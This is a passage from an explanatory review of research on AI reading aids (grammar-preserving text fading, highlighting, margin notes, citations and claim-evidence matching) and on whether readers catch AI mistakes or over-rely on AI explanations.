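Gu and colleagues chose to have the software fade text one paragraph at a time after trying the alternatives. When it handled one sentence at a time, it faded very little, because almost any cut noticeably changes a sentence's meaning. A paragraph usually has one main topic, so the software can fade more of it, sometimes whole sentences, while staying close to the main point. With a whole document, the software would have to select the most important ideas, and readers could disagree with the selection for entire passages. The faded text would still be legible,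 but Gu and colleagues expect people would get annoyed and turn the feature off.

An early version had a slider that let readers hide all words lighter than a chosen shade. Readers who hid the grey words could no longer notice when the software had wrongly faded one, unless they remembered what was there. The slider also distracted some people from reading and intimidated others, and comprehension scores with it were not clearly better than with the fixed display. The final version has only an on/off switch.

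In the main experiment, one participant asked for a slider to adjust the greying and another wanted to hide the grey words entirely. Such requests are a problem for AI-resilient design in general, because the clutter people want to remove may be what lets them catch an error. A possible compromise is to hide the words only while the reader holds down a key, so that the full text returns when they release it.

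### Earlier ways of making words stand out

The idea of changing how text looks to guide readers predates GP-TSM. Gu and colleagues describe a 2010 prototype called QuickSkim that used eye tracking to detect when someone started skimming and then faded words such as articles and conjunctions. In 2014, Brath and Banissi proposed varying the thickness of letters according to how common each word was. Neither proposal included a test of whether it helped people read.

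Methods based on word frequency need no language model and are good at picking out unusual words, but they ignore how the words in a sentence depend on each other. In the sentence about the drug, such a method would tend to fade "the", "in", "of" and "a", along with "most", "under" and "although". The words left prominent would be something like "drug, company, launched, March, blood, pressure, patients, headaches". A skimmer would have to guess how these words connect, and might guess wrong. "Not" is also very common, and fading it can reverse the apparent meaning of a sentence.

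Other systems avoid this problem by marking whole sentences, which are grammatical because they are complete. HiText uses a neural network to rank sentences by importance and highlights the highest-ranked ones most strongly. Scim, a tool for skimming scientific papers, highlights sentences in different colours depending on which aspect of the paper they cover, and lets readers choose how many highlights they want. But when a long sentence contains one important clause and thirty words of detail, these systems mark all of it or none of it, whereas GP-TSM can keep the clause and fade the detail.

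QuickSkim, HiText and Scim also leave the original text on the page, so their mistakes are in principle as visible as GP-TSM's. Gu and colleagues' main contribution is a way of choosing which words to fade so that the prominent words can be read as prose, which saves skimmers effort.

Fading can also go wrong if it greys out the words people are looking for. *CorpusStudio* (2025) describes a writing tool that retrieves sentences from earlier work and can grey out the words that recur across them. One user couldn't think of a reason to want this, because the repeated words were the ones they were trying to match. Another didn't notice the greying. Two others preferred it, though one said their eyes still went to the grey words. Repeated words are redundant when someone wants to see what is new in each sentence, but a writer looking for a common phrase to imitate needs them.

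### The technical limits, and which ones have eased

Gu and colleagues estimate that the 2024 version took two to three minutes to process a passage of about 450 words. The people in their experiment didn't have to wait, because the software had processed the passages in advance, but someone opening a new web page would have to wait.

The procedure explains most of the delay. In each round, the software sends eight requests for a shortened paragraph and up to eight more to grade the grammar. *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?* (2024), a follow-up that tracked readers' eyes, used texts with five shades, which take four rounds of cuts to produce. One such paragraph therefore needs up to 64 requests for the four rounds and eight more for a last round in which nothing changes, or up to 72 in total. The software could send the eight requests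 of a round at the same time and process several paragraphs at once, but it can't start a round until the previous one has finished.

Liang, Chen and colleagues needed a much faster method for *Desirable Unfamiliarity* (2025), because they wanted to mark the key words in speech while people were still dictating. They report that the original method took around 40 seconds for about 200 words and that their version took less than five. Their version has only two levels, marked and unmarked. It sends eight identical requests at once and, instead of scoring the answers, picks the one that marks a middling amount of text. It is faster mainly because it does less work. They used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024. Today's models would probably make the full method faster too, but this is a guess based on general progress.

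A harder problem is that GP-TSM can shade the same paragraph differently from run to run, so two people discussing a report might see different words in black. Choosing the best of eight candidates makes a bad result less likely, but Gu and colleagues admit that their scoring can miss the best one. Liang and colleagues still requested eight answers with the newer model, and they added a refresh button in case the result was unstable. Storing one result for each document would give everyone the same shading, but that shading might be bad.

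People also had trouble telling the greys apart. Even the lightest shade must be dark enough to read, so the many levels in a complicated sentence have to fit into a narrow range. The shades are harder still to distinguish because a threefold increase in opacity looks like less than a twofold one. Some participants in the main experiment found the lightest grey hard to read, and others wanted an explanation of what the shades meant. In the eye-tracking follow-up, the experimenters explained the shading beforehand with an example passage, which is an easy way to address that confusion. Liang and colleagues' two levels are easier to distinguish than five, but readers can no longer choose how much detail to skip.

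In 2024, GP-TSM also sent every paragraph to OpenAI, which is a serious privacy problem for medical records or the case files that judges read. Gu and colleagues suggest using open-source models that respect data privacy. The procedure does not depend on GPT-4 in particular, but a different model might make worse cuts, so someone would have to test it.

A better model wouldn't make faded text easier to read for people with low vision. Even text that meets the contrast guidelines can be harder to read than plain black text, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that fading may make documents less accessible. The eye-tracking follow-up doesn't show how serious this problem is, because all its participants had normal or corrected vision. Keeping every word black and underlining the important ones would avoid the loss of contrast but make the page busier.

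## What fading and highlighting do to readers

People who skim understand less of what they read, and they don't seem to be good at choosing what to skip. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which faster reading reduced comprehension of important and trivial points equally. *Why Do Skimmers Perform Better with Grammar-Preserving Text Saliency Modulation (GP-TSM)?*, the eye-tracking follow-up, cites research that may help explain this. Even in ordinary reading, people skip about a third of English words. When they skim, a word's length is the best predictor of whether they skip it, ahead of how common or predictable it is. Words as short as "not", "may" and "if" can change what a sentence means.

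GP-TSM fades words that a skimmer could do without, so it partly determines which words readers skip. This should help if its selection is better than the reader's would be. But it could also do harm, because readers who follow the shading will pay less attention to faded words, including any that should not have been faded.

### Reading exam passages with GP-TSM

Gu and colleagues ran two experiments with passages from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. Each passage was about 450 words long and came with four comprehension questions. In both experiments, every participant tried all the displays, with a different passage for each. Participants had up to ten minutes per passage and were told to work as fast as they could.

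The preliminary experiment had 18 participants and took place before the software was fully automatic, so a person chose the best of GPT-4's answers, undid any rewording and corrected the grammar. With this supervised version of GP-TSM, participants finished in 7.9 minutes on average, compared with 9.3 for plain text. They also got about half a question more right out of four, but with so few people, a difference that small could easily be chance.

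Participants answered about 0.75 more comprehension questions correctly with a version that had a slider for hiding the grey words than with plain text, a statistically significant difference (p = .047). They weren't significantly faster, perhaps because some spent time playing with the slider. The slider version produced the only clear gain in comprehension over plain text in this experiment, but Gu and colleagues later removed the slider, partly because it let readers hide the software's mistakes.

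The main experiment tested the automatic software on 18 new people. It replaced the slider version with a display that faded words according to how common they were, a method proposed in some earlier systems. This display greyed about as many words as GP-TSM did, so any difference between the two should come from which words were grey.

| | GP-TSM | Plain text | Fading by word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
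| Average time | 8 min 7 s | 9 min 15 s | 9 min 30 s |
| Comprehension score | higher than plain text (p = .021) | baseline | lower than plain text (p = .045) |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 5.13 | 5.21 |
| Stress and annoyance (1 to 7) | 2.32 | 2.29 | 4.57 |
| "The choice of what to gray out made sense" (1 to 7) | 5.91 | not asked | 2.38 |
| Would use it to read online (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

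Readers took about 12% less time with GP-TSM and also scored higher. If the displays made no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (p = .021). The scores are the best evidence that GP-TSM helps. They are better evidence than the participants' own ratings because people can't improve their test scores just to please the experimenters.

But the ten-minute time limit makes the result harder to interpret. Participants averaged 9 minutes 15 seconds with plain text, so many of them must have been close to the limit. They may have answered more questions correctly with GP-TSM partly because they had time to finish.

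The task also involved more than skimming. Participants spent about eight or nine minutes on a passage and its questions, while most adults can read 450 words in two or three. They could look back at the text while answering. One said that GP-TSM made it easier to search for the ideas they needed to answer a question, and another described skimming the black words and then returning to parts of the text for details. The experiment therefore shows that GP-TSM helps people answer questions about a difficult text they can consult, but it didn't test what people remember after skimming a report once.

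### When software fades the wrong words

The display based on word frequency is the closest these experiments came to testing bad fading. It left every word on the page in its original order, as GP-TSM does, yet people understood less with it than with plain text. If readers could ignore unhelpful shading, they should have scored as well as they did with plain text. So keeping every word on the page does not guarantee that readers will recover from a bad choice of which words to fade.

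This is more worrying because participants could tell that something was wrong. They rated the choice of grey words only 2.38 out of 7 for making sense, and they tended to think they knew why certain words were lighter (4.83 out of 7). In Glassman and colleagues' terms, they had noticed the pattern and judged it bad, and they had the full text to help them recover, but they still did worse. A reader can know that the shading is poor in general without spotting the particular word that matters for a question.

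The display may instead have hurt comprehension by distracting people, not by steering them past important words. Constant changes of shade within a sentence may be annoying, and participants rated their stress and annoyance twice as high as with plain text. Gu and colleagues didn't track eye movements in this experiment, so they can't separate the two explanations. The evidence of harm is also fairly weak, because it comes from 18 people answering four questions each, and its p-value is just under the usual cut-off of .05.

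To test how much the grammar of the black words matters, Gu and colleagues made a third kind of fading by telling GPT-4 not to worry about grammar and removing the grammar score. After the reading tasks, participants saw the same passage side by side in this version and in GP-TSM. Fifteen of the 18 noticed a difference, and all fifteen preferred GP-TSM. Nine identified grammar as the difference, at least roughly.

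Gu and colleagues conclude that grammar is key to the improvement in reading efficiency, but the comparison supports only the weaker claim that people prefer grammatical fading when they see both versions. Nobody answered comprehension questions using the ungrammatical version, so readers might have scored just as well with it.

One participant explained the preference by saying, "When I skipped the gray parts I still understood everything." But someone who skips the grey parts can't know what was in them. Grammatical fading is easier to read because the black words form complete sentences, but this may also make readers trust it too much, since nothing seems to be missing where a condition or exception has faded.

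None of the GP-TSM studies described here deliberately faded important words to test whether readers would notice, or scored questions about faded details separately. This is a significant omission, because the main argument for using GP-TSM instead of a summary is that readers can catch GP-TSM's mistakes. GRE questions are meant to require close reading, so some answers probably depended on faded words, but the overall scores don't show how people did on those questions.

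A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a sentence like the earlier one about the blood pressure drug, fade "under sixty", and ask readers whether the drug is known to work for a woman of seventy. One group would read the faded text, another the plain text, and a third a summary that left the phrase out. GP-TSM would pass if the faded-text group did nearly as well as the plain-text group. If that group did nearly as badly as the summary group, keeping the words visible in grey would be of little practical use.

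### Where readers look

The eye-tracking study offers indirect evidence about what would happen in such a test. In it, 24 college students read GRE passages, some with GP-TSM and some in plain text. They rested their chins on a stand and read one paragraph at a time at their own pace. The researchers compared how long people looked at words of each shade with how long they looked at the same words in plain text. They discarded some or all of the data from three students because of recording problems.

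| Shade in GP-TSM | Time per word with GP-TSM | Time per word in plain text | Skipped with GP-TSM | Skipped in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 304 ms | 291 ms | 25% | 30% |
| Darkest grey | 270 ms | 302 ms | 25% | 21% |
| Middle grey | 195 ms | 277 ms | 45% | 35% |
| Light grey | 193 ms | 296 ms | 39% | 29% |
| Lightest grey | 184 ms | 289 ms | 44% | 28% |

With GP-TSM's shading, people spent about 36% less time on the lightest words than on the same words in plain text, and skipped them much more often. They spent only about 4% more time on the black words. The shading mainly reduced the attention people gave to grey words, and most of that attention did not go to the black ones.

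This is partly reassuring. Readers still looked at more than half of even the lightest words, whereas they can't look at words that a summary leaves out. They also treated the darkest grey almost like black. Many readers would therefore probably see "under sixty" in the blood pressure drug example. They would be more likely to miss a qualifier in the lightest grey. But readers can look at a word without understanding its importance, and these averages don't separate qualifiers from ordinary details.

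Participants seemed to use some of their own judgment when reading faded text, although they differed a lot in how often they departed from the shading. They looked for longer at faded words like "therefore" and "however", which one of Gu and colleagues' participants had complained about losing. When the software faded a very long stretch, people tended to read at least some of it, perhaps because skipping so much made them uneasy. They also looked at the beginnings and ends of paragraphs even when these were faded.

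The researchers also saw readers jump back to earlier parts of the text, and interpret this as evidence that people return to skipped details when they need them. That may be right, but readers may also jump back because they are confused. Liang and colleagues, who tracked people's eyes as they reread text they had dictated, treat such jumps as a sign that the text is hard to understand. To tell which explanation is correct, one would need to know what the reader missed and whether she found it.

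The eye-tracking study did not clearly show that people perform better with GP-TSM, despite its title. Participants correctly answered an average of 0.71 out of two questions with GP-TSM and 0.62 with plain text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the task less mentally demanding with GP-TSM (3.29 against 4.04 out of 7) and reported working less hard. But they rated their success slightly lower, though that difference might be due to chance.

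Two comprehension questions are too few to rule out a real benefit. The tasks also differed. Gu and colleagues' participants could search a whole passage for answers, while the eye-tracking participants saw single paragraphs and sometimes got the questions only after reading. Still, the evidence that the automatic version improves comprehension comes mainly from one experiment with 18 people.

The evidence also comes from a narrow group of readers. All but one of the 36 participants in Gu and colleagues' two experiments were under 35, and on average the participants rated their own English above 8 out of 10. The eye-tracking study used college students who were native speakers or proficient in English. Readers who struggle with English might gain more from fading, because long sentences are harder for them, or they might be worse at noticing when the words left in black omit part of the meaning.

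GRE passages may also suit GP-TSM particularly well because they are short essays in which most paragraphs develop one idea, so there is usually a main point to keep and some detail to fade. A paragraph in a contract may contain six obligations, and a reader may need only the fourth. Gu and colleagues say they don't know how well the method works for legal documents, technical manuals or everyday messages.

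### Highlights and summaries of dictated text

Liang and colleagues tested a very different kind of text. They asked 20 university students to dictate social media posts of about 250 to 300 words and then read them carefully. Each student tried five displays:

- a raw transcript
- a transcript that software corrected every ten seconds
- a corrected transcript with keywords in bold
- a corrected transcript that highlighted the words chosen by a simplified, two-level GP-TSM
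- a rewritten version about 80% as long as the original

When people reread their posts, the keywords guided their eyes better than GP-TSM did. People looked longer and more often at highlighted words than at other words in both displays, but the difference was roughly 44% to 60% larger with keywords, depending on the measure. Nine participants complained about GP-TSM, and one said there was "too much emphasis" to process the information easily. Highlighting long stretches of text gives readers little idea of where to look. A few bold words stand out more, though one participant found them too scattered to piece together.

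Steering readers more strongly helps when the software has chosen the right words, but makes other words easier to miss when it hasn't. Liang and colleagues found that keywords drew the eye more strongly, but they report no comprehension scores, so this doesn't show that people understood more. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, emphasizing the rarer words made people understand less. The two systems chose words differently, but a designer who judged them only by how strongly they drew the eye could easily pick the wrong one.

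Fifteen of the 20 participants ranked the rewritten version first for rereading, and participants overall significantly preferred it to GP-TSM. They jumped back within a line about 8.5 times per post when reading it, compared with about 15 times for the raw transcript, the corrected transcript and the keyword display. But they looked at its words more often and for longer, by 13% to 16%, probably because some of the words weren't their own. Liang and colleagues conclude that rewriting made the posts easier to understand even though it introduced unfamiliar words.

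This challenges the idea that people want their original text kept intact. But these participants had just spoken every sentence themselves, so they were unusually well placed to notice a change of meaning. One did notice that the rewritten version sometimes misinterpreted what they had said. A person reading a summary of someone else's report has no such memory to compare it with. The rewritten version also kept most of the original length, so it was closer to a careful edit than to a typical summary.

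Even people who know what they said can only notice a change if they look at it. While dictating, participants spent 7% to 11% of their time reading continuously, whichever display they had. Nine said they deliberately avoided looking at the screen because it distracted them. A display that depends on people catching errors as they speak would therefore mostly fail, and asking them to check after they finish makes more sense.

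### What legal professionals thought of GP-TSM

Lawyers are a good group to ask about fading because they have a lot to read and small words can matter greatly. Swoopes and colleagues interviewed 22 legal professionals, who had worked in the profession for an average of 16.5 years. Fifteen said they often or very often rely on skimming for long documents. Some warned that skimming leads to mistakes, such as missing a hidden clause or relying too much on what similar documents usually say.

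Eight participants said GP-TSM resembled the way they already highlight documents. Among those who compared it with AI-generated summaries, ten preferred GP-TSM and four preferred summaries. Those who preferred GP-TSM liked having the full text in view, and one said of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out."

Of the four who preferred summaries, one wanted an interpretation rather than a modified version of the original, and another thought GP-TSM would be more useful to people who aren't experienced lawyers. A third found it hard to ignore the grey words and kept trying to read everything. GP-TSM would save this person little time, but someone who keeps reading the grey words is also the least likely to be misled when the tool fades words that matter.

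Nine participants worried about missing important details, such as the phrases "at least" and "at minimum" or the difference between "must" and "may". Skimmers already tend to skip short words like these, and fading them could make that worse. Another participant, who liked GP-TSM, said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading". Using the tool this way could lead to overreliance, because a lawyer who hasn't already read the contract can't spot a bad fade from memory and has only the shading as a guide.

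The interviews are better evidence of what lawyers worry about than of how they would behave. Only the first participant tried the software directly; the others watched a demonstration. The examples were research papers on human–computer interaction rather than legal documents, so nobody had to find a faded "must" in a real contract. Two participants were interested in further testing, and the suggestions included a test comparing comprehension after reading only the emphasized words with comprehension after reading the full text. This would measure how much comprehension people lose by ignoring the grey words, which Gu and colleagues' experiments don't do.

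### Who chooses what to mark

When software highlights a text, readers no longer have to decide what is important. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software*, cite earlier work on highlighting suggesting that making this decision can improve comprehension, although it may take more mental effort. If so, automatic highlighting might save readers effort but reduce how much they learn.

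Joshi and Vogel tested a related idea in which AI writes comments in the margin beside selected text. They recruited people online, including some in their fifties and sixties, so their samples varied more in age than those in the GP-TSM experiments. Participants read non-fiction texts of about 500 words, written for readers aged around 13 or 14. Two hours later they had 60 seconds to answer six multiple-choice questions on each text from memory.

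In one experiment, 26 people asked an AI questions in a separate chat panel or in comments attached to the text. Seventeen ranked the comments first, and many said it was easier and more intuitive to ask about a passage by selecting it. Their questions in the comments also included less context, because they could select a sentence and write "this" instead of describing it. But the comments had no significant effect on comprehension.

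Another experiment compared two ways of choosing which passages the AI would summarize in the margin. Thirty people selected three passages themselves or pressed a button to let the AI choose. Selecting by hand took more effort and 39 more seconds, but 23 of the 30 ranked it first. The median rating for how much the notes felt like their own was about 50 out of 100 when they chose the passages and about 7 when the AI did.

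The AI also tended to place its notes near the beginning of the document, while people spread theirs more evenly. Readers might easily overlook this, and even if every note was accurate, the placement could mislead them about where the important material was. One participant said that selecting passages had made them read the document, and worried that automatic notes would encourage people not to read it at all.

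Comprehension again didn't differ significantly. A third experiment compared six kinds of notes, from summaries written entirely by AI to notes written without it, and also found no measurable effect of AI involvement on comprehension. People felt more ownership of notes when they did more of the work, but generally preferred the quicker and easier methods.

These results are mild evidence that letting AI write notes doesn't ruin comprehension. But the test was demanding, with ten seconds per question after a two-hour gap, and the first two samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The notes also weren't designed to contain errors, so the experiments don't show whether people would catch a margin note that misrepresented the passage beside it.

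### Linking text to figures

Highlights can also take readers from one part of a document to another. Hwang, Kambhamettu and colleagues (*Surfacing Structure in Documents through AI-Generated Cross-Modal Links*, 2026) built a reading tool for scientific papers that connects parts of a figure to the sentences that discuss them. Clicking on a point in a figure opens a panel with an AI-written description and links to related passages. These links matter for AI-resilience because the context needed to judge a claim is often elsewhere in the document. In one of their quiz questions, the relevant details were 62 paragraphs apart.

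In a test of the reader with 18 engineering students, some had the links and others had the same paper without them. Everyone had 25 minutes to read the paper and answer ten short questions with the paper open. Two independent markers gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. Students with the links gave a larger number of fully correct answers, and there was no evidence that they took longer or found the task harder.

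The reported p-value of 0.0000294 looks remarkably low for such a small experiment. It probably comes from treating every answer as if a different person had given it. The test statistic, U, was 5,042.5, but it could not have exceeded 81 if the test had compared 18 people in two groups. Answers from the same student aren't independent, since a strong student will tend to do well on most questions. The links may well have helped, but the p-value greatly understates the uncertainty.

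The comparison also favored the links. Hwang and colleagues turned off the browser's search function for both groups because it overlapped with the links. In ordinary use, students without the links could have searched for a term and found some of the same passages. The experiment therefore shows that the links worked better than scrolling, but it didn't compare them with browser search.

The AI-generated material was also unusually clean. Hwang and colleagues regenerated it with GPT-5 and edited about five of the more than 90 descriptions by hand for grammar and clarity. This was reasonable for testing whether good links help, but it leaves open what happens when a link goes to the wrong passage or a description misreads a figure.

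In an earlier trial of the reader, fourteen people, most of them researchers or research students, read a paper while thinking aloud. Half of them opened the AI-written descriptions. Some found the descriptions helpful, while others thought they were too general or repetitive. Participants sometimes followed the links to the original passages to check whether a description was right, which Hwang and colleagues had not expected when they designed the reader.

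## Showing sources and evidence beside an answer

Readers can check an AI-written answer more easily if the interface shows its sources. Evidence is material that people can use to judge for themselves whether the answer is right, such as the report that the answer summarizes. An explanation is an argument that the system generates for its answer. It may quote evidence, but the system selects the quotation and interprets it for the reader.

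The difference matters most when the answer is wrong. Someone who opens the report may find a sentence that contradicts the answer, or notice that nothing supports it, while someone with only the explanation may get a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

### From a bare citation to a matched claim

Interfaces differ in how much checking they leave to the reader. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, give the example of an AI summary of eight news reports about Hurricane Harvey. One sentence in the summary says that the storm quickly strengthened over unusually warm water and then reached Texas as a Category 5 hurricane. The reports support the part about warm water, but one of them says the storm was a Category 4 when it came ashore.

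The simplest aid is a bare citation, which only names or links to a source. To check the hurricane's category, a reader has to open the report and find the relevant sentence. If the summary cites several reports, she may have to read them all. She may also open one that confirms the warm water and assume it supports the rest of the summary.

Showing a retrieved passage beside an answer saves the reader some searching. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that compares an answer with every paragraph of its source and displays the three whose wording best matches the answer. The tool can't invent text, because it only copies paragraphs. But it may show a paragraph that repeats the answer's words and leave out one that would refute the answer.

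A provenance link connects generated text to the source passage meant to support it. *TreeReader* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows an AI-written summary of each section of a scientific paper. When readers hover over the end of a key point, its source reference appears. The language model writes these references along with the summary, so it can get them wrong too. It also summarizes a long section from the summaries of its parts, so a mistake about one paragraph can carry over into the summary of the whole section. The panel beside such a section shows more summaries, and readers have to go down to a single paragraph to see the original text there.

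The most detailed aid splits an answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence. Xu and colleagues' system does this in four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the summary into claims that people can check separately.
2. The software searches the source documents for sentences that resemble a claim in meaning or share enough of its words.
3. A language model reads the claim with these sentences and decides whether they support it, contradict it or don't settle the matter.
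4. The interface labels the claim with this verdict and highlights the evidence in the source documents.

In the hurricane example, the system labels the claim about warm water as supported and the claim about Category 5 as contradicted. Clicking the second claim shows the sentences about Category 4.

The reader now searches much less, but the software makes more AI choices for her. The model can drop a qualification when it splits a sentence, the search can miss the decisive passage, and the verdict can be wrong. Xu and colleagues keep the original sentence and the highlighted evidence on the screen so that the reader can catch bad splits and bad verdicts. She would still have to read the documents to find a passage that the search missed.

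### An experiment with wrong answers

Irons and colleagues tested how well people catch wrong answers with different kinds of help. They recruited 162 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and gave them three popular-science articles about threatened animals. A language model had extracted five details from each article, such as where the study took place and what it found. All 15 answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write a plausible wrong version of each. For the article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, it changed the location from Scotland to Alberta, Canada. Each participant judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong.

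One group of 54 could open and search the full article. Another 54 saw only the three retrieved paragraphs, and the remaining 54 saw only an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
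| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The estimates follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Suppose people accept a share *a* of the right answers and catch a share *c* of the wrong ones. Then:

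accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*c*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*)

Subtracting the second line from the first and rearranging gives *c* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation group, this is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 0.40.

Both aids saved time, but people with explanations missed about 60% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for people with the full article. In Irons and colleagues' analysis, the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers than either of the other groups (p < .001), but was just as confident in its judgments.

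This problem is largely invisible in total accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08) because people with explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers. If the same rates held when only 10% of answers were wrong, people with explanations would make about 92 correct decisions out of 100, and people with the full article about 89. But people with explanations would accept about six wrong answers instead of three. A company that measured only overall accuracy might therefore choose to show explanations, even though people would accept twice as many wrong answers.

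Asking people whether they trusted the explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem either. The people who saw explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they trusted the AI that had written the answers more than those groups did.

Some features of the experiment put explanations at a disadvantage. The prompt told the model to justify each answer, but participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to mistake a one-sided justification for an independent assessment. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong, which may account for some of the errors people caught. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article to check the explanation's claims. A neutral prompt, a stronger model or access to the article might have reduced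 the harm.

The retrieved paragraphs worked well overall, but they may be less useful for complicated answers. The groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations (p = .02) and somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, though the second difference may be due to chance (p = .08). The paragraph group rejected more of these long answers than either other group, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them. Irons and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so it needs a separate test.

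### Explanations that people can check

An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), as summarized in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), also supports the finding that explanations and sources work differently. Explanations tended to make people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced overreliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. Inconsistencies in the output also signaled that it might be unreliable.

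Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when they make an answer verifiable. Suppose a program outputs that 391 is not prime. If it also shows that 391 = 17 × 23, anyone with a calculator can confirm the answer in seconds. If the explanation is only that the program examined the number carefully and found it to be composite, the user knows no more than before. The multiplication is evidence as well as explanation, because it settles the question without requiring the user to trust the system.

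By this standard, the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment were poor, because participants could judge whether an explanation sounded sensible but not whether it described the article accurately. Irons and colleagues suggest asking the model to argue both for and against an answer, and cite earlier work in which this seemed to reduce overreliance but not eliminate it. Readers would still need the source to decide which argument was right.

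Fok and Weld's standard also applies to interfaces that show how a system reached its answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes one for food scientists that draws on a database of facts that software extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The interface shows how the system divided the user's question into smaller ones, which database entry it chose for each term, and which facts it retrieved. One of the six food scientists who tried it got few results about heart disease. The displayed steps showed that the system had searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The scientist chose a broader entry, ran the search again and got more results.

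This display was useful because a specialist could check and change each step. The written reasoning that many chatbots now show is harder to use this way. It may not accurately record how the model reached its answer, and a long, plausible argument could persuade people just as a shorter explanation does. Readers can check a calculation or quotation in it, but they have to trust a statement that the model "considered the alternatives".

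### Less trust, but no more editing

PaperTrail is a more ambitious attempt to give researchers evidence they can check. It answers questions about a set of scientific papers, splits each answer into claims and matches them with claims from the papers. Beside the answer, it lists relevant claims from the papers, on blue-green cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it leaves them out.

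Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared it with a chatbot whose source links brought up the original text. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used both interfaces to improve two 300-word AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism.

Participants trusted the language model less after using PaperTrail than after using ordinary source links, with average ratings of 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7 (p = .015, d = 0.44, a small to medium effect). But they didn't edit the drafts more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much of each draft remained after editing, on a scale where 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, which is not a significant difference (p = .313). Participants' confidence in their edits and in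 the final text didn't differ significantly either.

Lack of time probably explains part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the tool took around 90 seconds to answer a new question, although it also offered prepared questions with instant answers. One participant made no edits and spent the time asking questions to check the model's accuracy. Another admitted to depending on the AI more because there was so little time to revise. Participants also rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface (p = .026), and one complained that it was cluttered on a small laptop screen.

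The lower trust doesn't necessarily reflect better judgment. An answer of a few paragraphs has to leave out most of what four papers contain, so even a good answer will produce red cards. Someone who sees a column of red cards may lose trust in the model even when its selection was sensible.

The editing score also doesn't show whether people fixed the errors that mattered. Changing "Category 5" to "Category 4" would correct a serious mistake by replacing one word, but it would count as much less editing than rewriting a correct sentence for style. Martin-Boyle and colleagues didn't plant errors in the model's drafts, so they couldn't count how many errors each person caught. The experiment is good evidence that people can become more sceptical without rewriting more, but it doesn't show whether PaperTrail led them to make better edits.

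### When sources don't help

Sources help only if people look at them. Irons and colleagues told participants to check every answer, and excluded articles for which someone had barely used the available help. Their results therefore show how evidence affects people who look at it, not how often people look. Outside such experiments, people often don't look at the sources. Schott and colleagues cite several studies in which people visited fewer sources when they had an AI-written answer, including a study of 21 expert users.

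Schott and colleagues' own experiment with an academic search engine had less clear results. Thirty social scientists and students spent up to ten minutes searching for research, once with an AI summary of the top five results and once without. The summary had numbered links to the results it described. People opened 3.8 results on average with the summary and 4.7 without it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The summary also had no significant effect on workload, satisfaction, confidence or how useful people found the search engine.

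By default, the interface showed only about half of the summary, and people expanded it an average of about once per search. Any error or important detail in the hidden half was easy to miss. One participant thought the summary was redundant because they would have to check it anyway.

Even people who open the evidence may use it only to confirm what they have already read. Before designing VArify, Lee and colleagues gave five graduate students a chatbot that showed the retrieved facts in tables beside its answer. The researchers added errors to the system and warned participants that answers might be wrong. Participants tended to read the answer first and then look for matching entries in the tables, which contained so many facts that participants could often find something similar. One stopped checking whenever an answer matched their expectations, and another accepted answers that "looked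 generic enough".

VArify therefore shows a summary of the evidence first and reveals the answer only after the user ticks a box. This led one of the six food scientists to look through the evidence before reading the answer, but another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their small studies don't show that the design reduces overreliance.

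A citation can also be wrong or fail to support the claim it accompanies. Schott and colleagues had two language models summarize the results of ten searches and checked the summaries by hand. Llama 4 Scout gave wrong or invented study numbers in four cases. Only five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries were fully correct. Both models are now old, but Google's AI Overviews also contain some claims that appear in none of the pages they cite. Readers can discover the problem by opening the citation, but those who take its presence as a sign of accuracy are worse off than if there were no citation.

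Sometimes the answer matches the evidence the system retrieved, but the evidence is wrong. One food scientist using VArify was surprised by a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, the yellow compound in turmeric. The database included this claim, so a link to the database would have appeared to confirm it. VArify also displays the sentence the software extracted each claim from, and this one described an experiment in which researchers injected curcumin into blueberries. A provenance link is much more useful when it leads to the original text.

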